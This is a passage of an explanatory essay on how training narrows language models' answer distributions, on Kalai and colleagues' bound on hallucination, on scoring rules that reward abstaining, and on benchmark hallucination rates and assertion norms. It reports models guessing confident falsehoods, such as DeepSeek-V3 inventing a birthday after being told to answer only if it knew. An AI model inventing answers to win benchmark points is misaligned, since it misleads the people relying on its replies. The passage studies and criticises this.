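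Models differ greatly in how much their answers vary. Liu found that Qwen3-14B gave answers that all fell into a single group for 28.5% of questions, compared with 5.5% for a small Llama 3 model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. Jang and colleagues, however, found that a Mistral-7B model with instruction training failed all five of their random-choice tasks. The two studies may have used different versions of Mistral-7B, but the contrast suggests that a model can fail at choosing randomly and still give varied answers to factual questions.

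### How training narrows the answers

Developers first train a model to continue text, then train it to follow instructions and produce replies that people prefer. Much of the narrowing happens in the later stages. Before instruction training, Qwen3-14B's answers fell into a single group for only 1.0% of Liu's questions. Qwen3-8B's random digits also narrowed, from an effective number of 9.6 before the later stages to 2.1 after them.

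The developers of OLMo-2, an open model, released versions from every stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could again measure the share of probability that would have to move to match the target, this time at each stage. The share rose from 0.24 after the initial training to 0.32 after training on example replies, 0.41 after training on human preferences and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Extra training on computer code did not have this effect on a Qwen2.5 model, so further training as such does not seem to be the cause.

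Yang and colleagues found a similar reduction in the effective number of next tokens for Llama models. Instruction and preference training usually cut this number by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Because the measure counts tokens, it also falls when a model merely settles on a style, such as opening every reply with "Sure".

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) offers an explanation. When people disagree about which reply is better, standard preference training can raise the share of people favouring each reply to the 10th or even the 100th power before rescaling. This has the same form as lowering the temperature to 0.1 or 0.01. The probabilities would stay even only if the replies were exactly tied. If people's preferences among ten replies were spread like the ten-option list, from 0.08 to 0.12, the 10th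 power would give the most popular reply a probability of 0.35, and the 100th would give it 0.99.

Other studies qualify this account. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found that a model fits the range of human replies less well when its training gives some replies more weight than others, even if the weights are random. Some of the loss therefore comes from unequal weighting itself, regardless of what people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they should match, and that training on examples can correct both too much and too little variety. In Liu's comparison, Tulu-3's answers fell into a single group on only 0.5% of questions despite its preference training, so the method of training matters a great deal.

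### Would the belief rules permit an answer?

If we treat output probabilities as credences, they are often uneven enough for the belief rules to permit a non-trivial answer. The table applies the three rules at θ = 0.8 to distributions from this section.

| Distribution | Threshold rule | Odds rule | Stability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B's digits before instruction training | Each digit is wrong | Nothing uncertain | Nothing uncertain |
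| Qwen3-8B's digits as released | One of the two leading digits is right | One of the two leading digits is right | One of the two leading digits is right |
| The ten-option list after the 100th power | The leader is right | The leader is right | The leader is right |

The first row matches the results for the ten-option list. In the other rows, the three rules agree. They would also agree on any factual question where one answer had a probability above 0.8, which probably includes most of the questions where Liu got the same answer ten times. Such agreement was far from guaranteed in formal models with random distributions, but later training often produces an answer dominant enough to satisfy even the stability rule.

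The mild bias in *Rigel-Ladon* would probably not be enough for the odds rule to discard the other options. If one of twelve options has a probability of 0.18, the others average about 0.075, and the rule would discard only those below 0.045.

However, the belief rules assume that the probabilities reflect the evidence, and they include no test of whether this is so. Under the odds rule, the ten-option list supports no uncertain belief at first, but it does after a training method raises its probabilities to the 100th power, even though nobody has learned anything new about the options. Treating output probabilities as credences would not ensure that they reflect the evidence. As the philosopher Schwarz points out, some of the founders of Bayesian theory thought that a person's credences *ought* to match the support from the evidence, but none thought that they did so by definition.

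### Evidence or habit

One way to tell whether a model's preference reflects evidence or habit is to change something that should not matter. Gu and colleagues asked for an even choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", and the model tended to pick "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it tended to pick "left" and "right". Kimi-k2.5's sensitivity to the language of the request is another sign of habit. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls, which also suggests habit.

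Such habits seem to come from the text that models learn from. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found traces of the later favourites in models before instruction training. A trace in one company's model could even predict the favourite of another company's model. Wagner and Abend mention earlier work in which models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow.

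On factual questions, by contrast, the answer a model rates most probable is often right. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tested 25 model configurations on about 11,000 questions, mostly multiple choice with a median of five options. GPT-6 Sol got 80% right, far more than habit alone could achieve, so much of the extra probability on such questions must reflect information the model has learned. Its confidence and accuracy still differed by 13 percentage points on average. For Jev, a model built to choose among options, the average gap was 5 points. But in separate experiments where the probabilities were known, Duan and colleagues found that models of this type often identified the most likely outcome and greatly overstated its probability.

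Language models' wrong answers do not always come from a preference for the more famous option. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested this with questions that compare two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous in 61% of all the questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those that the models got wrong. A preference for fame would have raised that share above 61%.

An output probability of 0.9 can have very different origins. If the model's answers at that level are right about nine times in ten on similar questions, and the probability stays about the same when the wording and order change, it gives a speaker about as much support as a fairly reliable report. If the probability changes when someone reorders the options, the speaker has no more reason to name an answer than to name a particular ticket as the winner of a fair lottery.

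## When language models should answer and when they do

For some questions, a language model has no evidence favouring one answer over another. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

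If a model has never seen a person's birthday, guessing it is very close to a fair lottery with 365 tickets. A birthday is related to almost nothing else about a person, so the model can't narrow it down by reasoning, as someone can when estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The safe replies are again "I don't know" and a statement of the odds, although Kalai and colleagues note that the odds can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

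### Facts that appear only once in training

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood produced by a language model. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often hallucinations come from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of equally probable options and independently of every other question. They also assume that the training text contains no errors, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that future questions resemble those in training.

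The bound uses Alan Turing's idea for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears there only once, then roughly 20% of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthday does not appear there at all. Kalai and colleagues call the first percentage the singleton rate. A model that imitates the text will still supply a date for people whose birthdays are missing, and that date will be wrong 364 times in 365.

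With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

*E* is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. *N* is the number of training examples, and δ (delta) measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a singleton rate of 0.2, 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the error rate must be at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 0.18. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 0.90, so the bound is negative and rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is hardly above the singleton rate, so with enough data the bound is close to the best possible.

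δ covers only the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*. It is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training text. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible dates gives each one 1/365, which is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the dates add nothing to δ. The model is perfectly calibrated in this sense, even though almost every date it gives is wrong.

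Suppose the model says "I don't know" about everyone it has never seen, although the training text always gives a date. This reply makes up 20% of the model's output and none of the text, so δ is 0.2 and the bound disappears. The model avoids the errors by departing from the text, but standard training discourages this, because whenever δ is not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

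The bound therefore does not show that every chatbot must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Later training can also change a model's calibration. They reproduce OpenAI results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

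The assumption that facts are arbitrary limits the result more than its other assumptions do. Mistakes in the training text or several ways of writing an answer would probably lead a model to make more errors, but many facts follow patterns. A model may have good evidence about the official language of a town it has never read about if it knows which country the town is in. An earlier version of the bound, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover questions or "I don't know" replies. *Innovation* (2026) adds that, without a further assumption about the probabilities, one form of the earlier bound becomes trivial when the training text is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

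### Making abstention worthwhile

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero. A guess at an unknown birthday then scores 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing raises the expected score however evenly the evidence is spread. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

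They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. The table gives the expected score for guessing a birthday, for giving an answer that is 80% likely to be correct, and for saying "no" when asked whether a stranger's birthday is 3 July.

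| Target *t* | Cost of an error | Birthday guess (*p* = 1/365) | Fairly safe answer (*p* = 0.8) | "No, not 3 July" (*p* = 364/365) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.80 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −1.00 | 0.97 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the cost at *t* = 0.75 as 2, but their formula makes it 3. A cost of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.)

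A little unevenness makes no difference here. If one date were ten times as likely as any other, its probability would still be 10/374, or 0.027, and naming it at *t* = 0.5 would lose 0.95 points on average. Someone who knew only the three-month season of the birthday would have about a 1 in 91 chance of naming the day.

Several American and Indian examinations have penalised wrong answers, as have some specialised tests for hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the target openly in the mainstream tests that developers compete on. When the target is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others. Stating it lets one model adapt to all of them, and researchers can check whether it does by comparing its accuracy and errors at different targets.

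### Comparison with a norm of assertion

A norm that required a credence above *t* would permit the same answers as the confidence target. But a norm only forbids some assertions, whereas the score also discourages excessive caution. At *t* = 0.9, a model that is 95% sure of an answer gives up half a point on average by abstaining. Larger violations also lose more points. At *t* = 0.75, an answer with a 0.74 probability of being correct loses 0.04 points on average, while a birthday guess loses almost 3.

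Like the threshold rule, the score allows lottery statements. Suppose a model is asked, for each of the 365 dates, whether a stranger's birthday falls on it. At *t* = 0.9, answering "no" every time earns 364 points and loses 9, for a total of 355, while abstaining every time earns nothing. The best strategy is therefore to give 365 answers that cannot all be true, as in Kyburg's paradox. If the odds alone cannot give knowledge, the knowledge norm forbids every one of these answers.

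This may do little harm in a quiz, because nobody combines the answers, but it matters more when a model writes a long reply. Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, the chance that all are true is only 0.82. At *t* = 0.9, each claim is worth making by itself, but the biography as a whole is not. Kalai and colleagues say it would be natural in such cases to count the errors instead of treating the whole reply as right or wrong.

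A confidence target also doesn't reward informativeness. The birthday question sets the required precision by asking for a day and a month. If the grader accepted ranges, "some day between January and December" would earn a full point at no risk. Kalai and colleagues say the model should give the most useful reply in which it is at least *t* confident. With an even spread over 365 dates and *t* at 0.75, that reply would have to cover at least 274 days.

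### Answer sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction is a general statistical method for finding how much an answer must cover. It turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%.

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers, of the same kind as the questions the model will face.
2. For each question, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high figure means that the correct answer was a surprise.
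3. Put the 99 figures in order and take the 90th lowest as the cutoff.
4. For a new question, calculate the same figure for every possible answer, and return all the answers whose figure is no higher than the cutoff.

If the new question is of the same kind as the others, the figure for its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that the figure does not exceed the cutoff and the set contains the correct answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although the sets will then usually be larger.

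The method cannot supply evidence that the model lacks. When the probabilities are evenly spread, a 90% set has to include about 90% of the options, or 329 dates. The simple version above cannot produce such a set if the model gives all 365 dates exactly the same probability, because it then returns either all of them or none. Breaking the ties at random would shorten the list to about 329 dates, but the choice of dates would be as arbitrary as naming 402 lottery tickets.

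The guarantee also applies to the average over all questions, not to each kind of question separately. Suppose 95% of the questions concern famous people, and the model gives their correct birthdays a probability close to 1. The cutoff will then normally be close to zero. For a stranger, every date has a figure of 0.997, so the method returns an empty set. That amounts to abstaining, which is sensible, but it means that coverage for strangers is zero while overall coverage still reaches 90%. A separate set of test questions about strangers would restore the guarantee for them, but the list of dates would then include most of the year.

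Another version of the method returns a vaguer claim instead of a list. The model starts with a specific answer, such as "3 July", and makes it less specific until it passes a cutoff calculated in much the same way. With an even spread, "in July" has a probability of 0.08 and "in the second half of the year" has a probability of 0.50. "Not in January" has a probability of 0.92, so it would pass at 90%, but the choice of January would again be arbitrary.

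### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the testing company Artificial Analysis that measures how models behave when they cannot answer a question correctly. Its 6,000 difficult questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and each has a short, exact answer. Models have to answer from memory, without search tools. They are told that abstaining is better than being wrong, so they should answer only if they are confident. Another model classifies each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

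The company defines a model's hallucination rate as:

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

In 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Jackson and colleagues also calculated a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

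Version 1.1 of the test came out in October 2026 and leaves out the questions that had become too easy. The table gives recent figures from Artificial Analysis' results page for the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and from two of the company's reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Date | Hallucination rate |
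|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |

In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The company then changed the questions, so the later figure of 59% does not show that the newer model guesses more.

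A rate of 59% means that GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not get fully right, and gave a partial answer or abstained on the rest. It does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. A model that answers more questions correctly can therefore have a higher rate. Suppose two models each give 200 wrong answers to 1,000 questions. If the first answers 600 correctly and the second 300, their rates are 200/400, or 50%, and 200/700, or 29%. The second model has the lower rate, although a smaller share of the answers it gives are right.

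On the results page, Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply approximately the following results.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 65% |
| Incorrect | 5% | 17% |
| Score if errors cost nothing (*t* = 0) | 59 | 65 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point (*t* = 0.5) | 54 | 48 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points (*t* = 0.75) | 45 | 13 |

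Claude Opus 5.5 does better under ordinary grading because it has slightly more knowledge or guesses more successfully. Gemini 4 Carbon does better once errors carry a substantial penalty. The last row assumes that the models would answer the same questions at every target. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues describe do not state a numerical target, so a model told that each error loses 3 points might abstain more often.

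The hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis describes as a measure of guessing, also doesn't account for how confident a model was. A model may have good reasons to give an answer a probability of 0.95 and still be wrong, and the test counts this error the same way as a wrong random guess at someone's birthday. A lucky guess counts as a correct answer. Researchers would have to look at the model's probabilities or repeat the questions to tell these cases apart, and Artificial Analysis asks each question only once.

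Hedges probably make no difference to the rate either. The graders mark a reply "not attempted" only when it contains no answer, so "I think it's 3 July, but I'm not sure" would apparently count as incorrect if the date was wrong, just as a flat assertion would. The rate also applies only to answers from memory. A model with a search tool might find the birthday, although Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

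Some mainstream tests have begun to reward abstention. Accuracy on these questions counts for 10% of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and a low hallucination rate counts for another 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) cites fewer hallucinations as one reason for that model's gains on the index.

This weighting works like a confidence target that varies with the model's record. For a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 10%, one more answer raises the index only if its probability of being correct is above about 0.59. With the same accuracy and a hallucination rate of 50%, the probability must be above about 0.77. The index therefore discourages wild guesses, but a developer would have to work out the target, whereas Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state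 it.

### What models expect a speaker to say

A low hallucination rate does not show whether a model understands what assertion requires of a speaker. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Assertion and Belief* using Moorean sentences of the form "*p*, but I don't believe it". They tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, K2-Horizon and Gemma families, and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without written reasoning before the answer.

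The models first judged whether statements by a speaker called Robin made sense. Overall, they accepted "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" less often than an ordinary sentence and more often than a contradiction, as people do. Changing the wording generally did not make the models more willing to accept it. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so was not asserting it, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without.

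Zheng and colleagues then described what Robin had seen and what she believed, and asked the models how likely she was to make each of four statements: that the gate was closed, that it was not closed, that she didn't know, and the Moorean sentence. When she had no evidence and no belief, no model rated either "The gate is closed" or the Moorean sentence as likely. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, gave "I don't know" 89% of its total rating in this case, and 82% when Robin had evidence on both sides and no opinion. Both cases resemble an even spread over two options, and in both the model rated abstaining as Robin's most likely response.

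When Robin had good evidence that the gate was closed but believed it was not, nearly all the models expected her to say it was not closed. Zheng and colleagues conclude that most of the models expect speakers to follow a norm of belief rather than one that requires good evidence. With reasoning, the K2-Horizon models fitted both norms equally well. However, the models were asked what Robin was likely to say. An honest person with an unreasonable belief will probably express it, whether or not she ought to, so the answers reveal less about what the models treat as proper.

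The researchers also reversed the task, giving the models one of Robin's statements and asking what her situation might be. A model that interpreted the Moorean sentence by thinking about speakers should have accepted only situations in which it expected Robin to say that sentence. But with reasoning, the models also accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they had ruled out, depending on the model family.

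The models' written reasoning suggests that many of their judgements came from applying a rule. Zheng and colleagues used another model to classify 1,741 pieces of reasoning about the Moorean sentence. When the sentence came without a context, 70% of the pieces cited a rule, such as that sincere assertion implies belief, and immediately rejected the sentence. Many named Moore's paradox. None used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she was in a position to assert.

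In another case, Robin had evidence for a statement, but a feeling kept her from believing it. The researchers consider the Moorean sentence acceptable there, but Claude Haiku 5.5 applied the rule and rejected it about half the time. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

The mismatch between the two tasks is the better evidence for this, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Most of the models were also fairly small, so larger ones may differ. All the questions were about Robin, so a model that predicts she will say "I don't know" when she has no evidence may still make up a birthday when someone asks it for one.

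Philosophers also disagree about whether models can assert anything. Zheng and colleagues cite Reto Gubelmann, who argued in 2024 that language models cannot yet perform speech acts, and a 2026 article by Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne on chatbots and "the edge of assertion". If Gubelmann is right, norms of assertion do not apply to a model's output, though they do apply to a person who repeats it. A confidence target can be useful either way, since an invented birthday misleads the reader whether or not the model asserted it.
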